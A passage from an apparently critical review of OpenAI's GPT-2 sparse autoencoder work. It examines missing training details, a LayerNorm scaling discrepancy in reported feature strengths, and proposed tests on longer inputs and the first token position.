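Other sources provide some of the missing details. Neuronpedia's *2-MLP_32K-OAI*, a configuration page for one of the released SAEs, lists a context size of 64 and OpenWebText as the dataset. But this is a third party's record of an SAE on the MLP output of layer 2, while the paper's main GPT-2 experiments use the residual stream at layer 8. It also isn't clear whether the dataset field refers to the text used to train the SAE or the text used later to find examples for its features. OpenAI has also released the training code and a file describing the available SAEs, which readers could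 check.

Gao and colleagues say that they rescale every input to length one and that the decoder directions also have length one. Yet they report that a feature for the first token usually has a strength between 14.6 and 14.8 on that token. A feature that strong would make the reconstruction many times longer than the input, unless other features cancelled most of it.

An appendix suggests an explanation. It says that, unless otherwise noted, the SAEs read activations directly after LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. For GPT-2 small's 768 entries, the result has a length of

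√768 ≈ 27.7

and a strength of about 14.7 is quite plausible on that scale. The two scales differ only by a constant factor, so the normalized error is the same on both. But someone who wanted to steer GPT-2 with one of these features could choose a strength almost 28 times too large or too small.

A sensitivity test for these SAEs could start with longer inputs. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct even in 64-token inputs, and they suspect 64 tokens may be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Scoring the GPT-2 SAEs on inputs of 256 and 1,024 tokens would show whether they fail beyond their training length, as Bloom's did.

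In the same test, a paper could report the first position separately, because averaging over all positions hides a conflict between two measures. In most layers, reconstructions of the first position's activations, which have very large norms, had a lower normalized error than those at other positions but harmed the model's predictions more.

Both checks can use the released SAEs. Measuring agreement between seeds would take a new training run, and for a fair comparison, a researcher would first have to find out which text OpenAI used.
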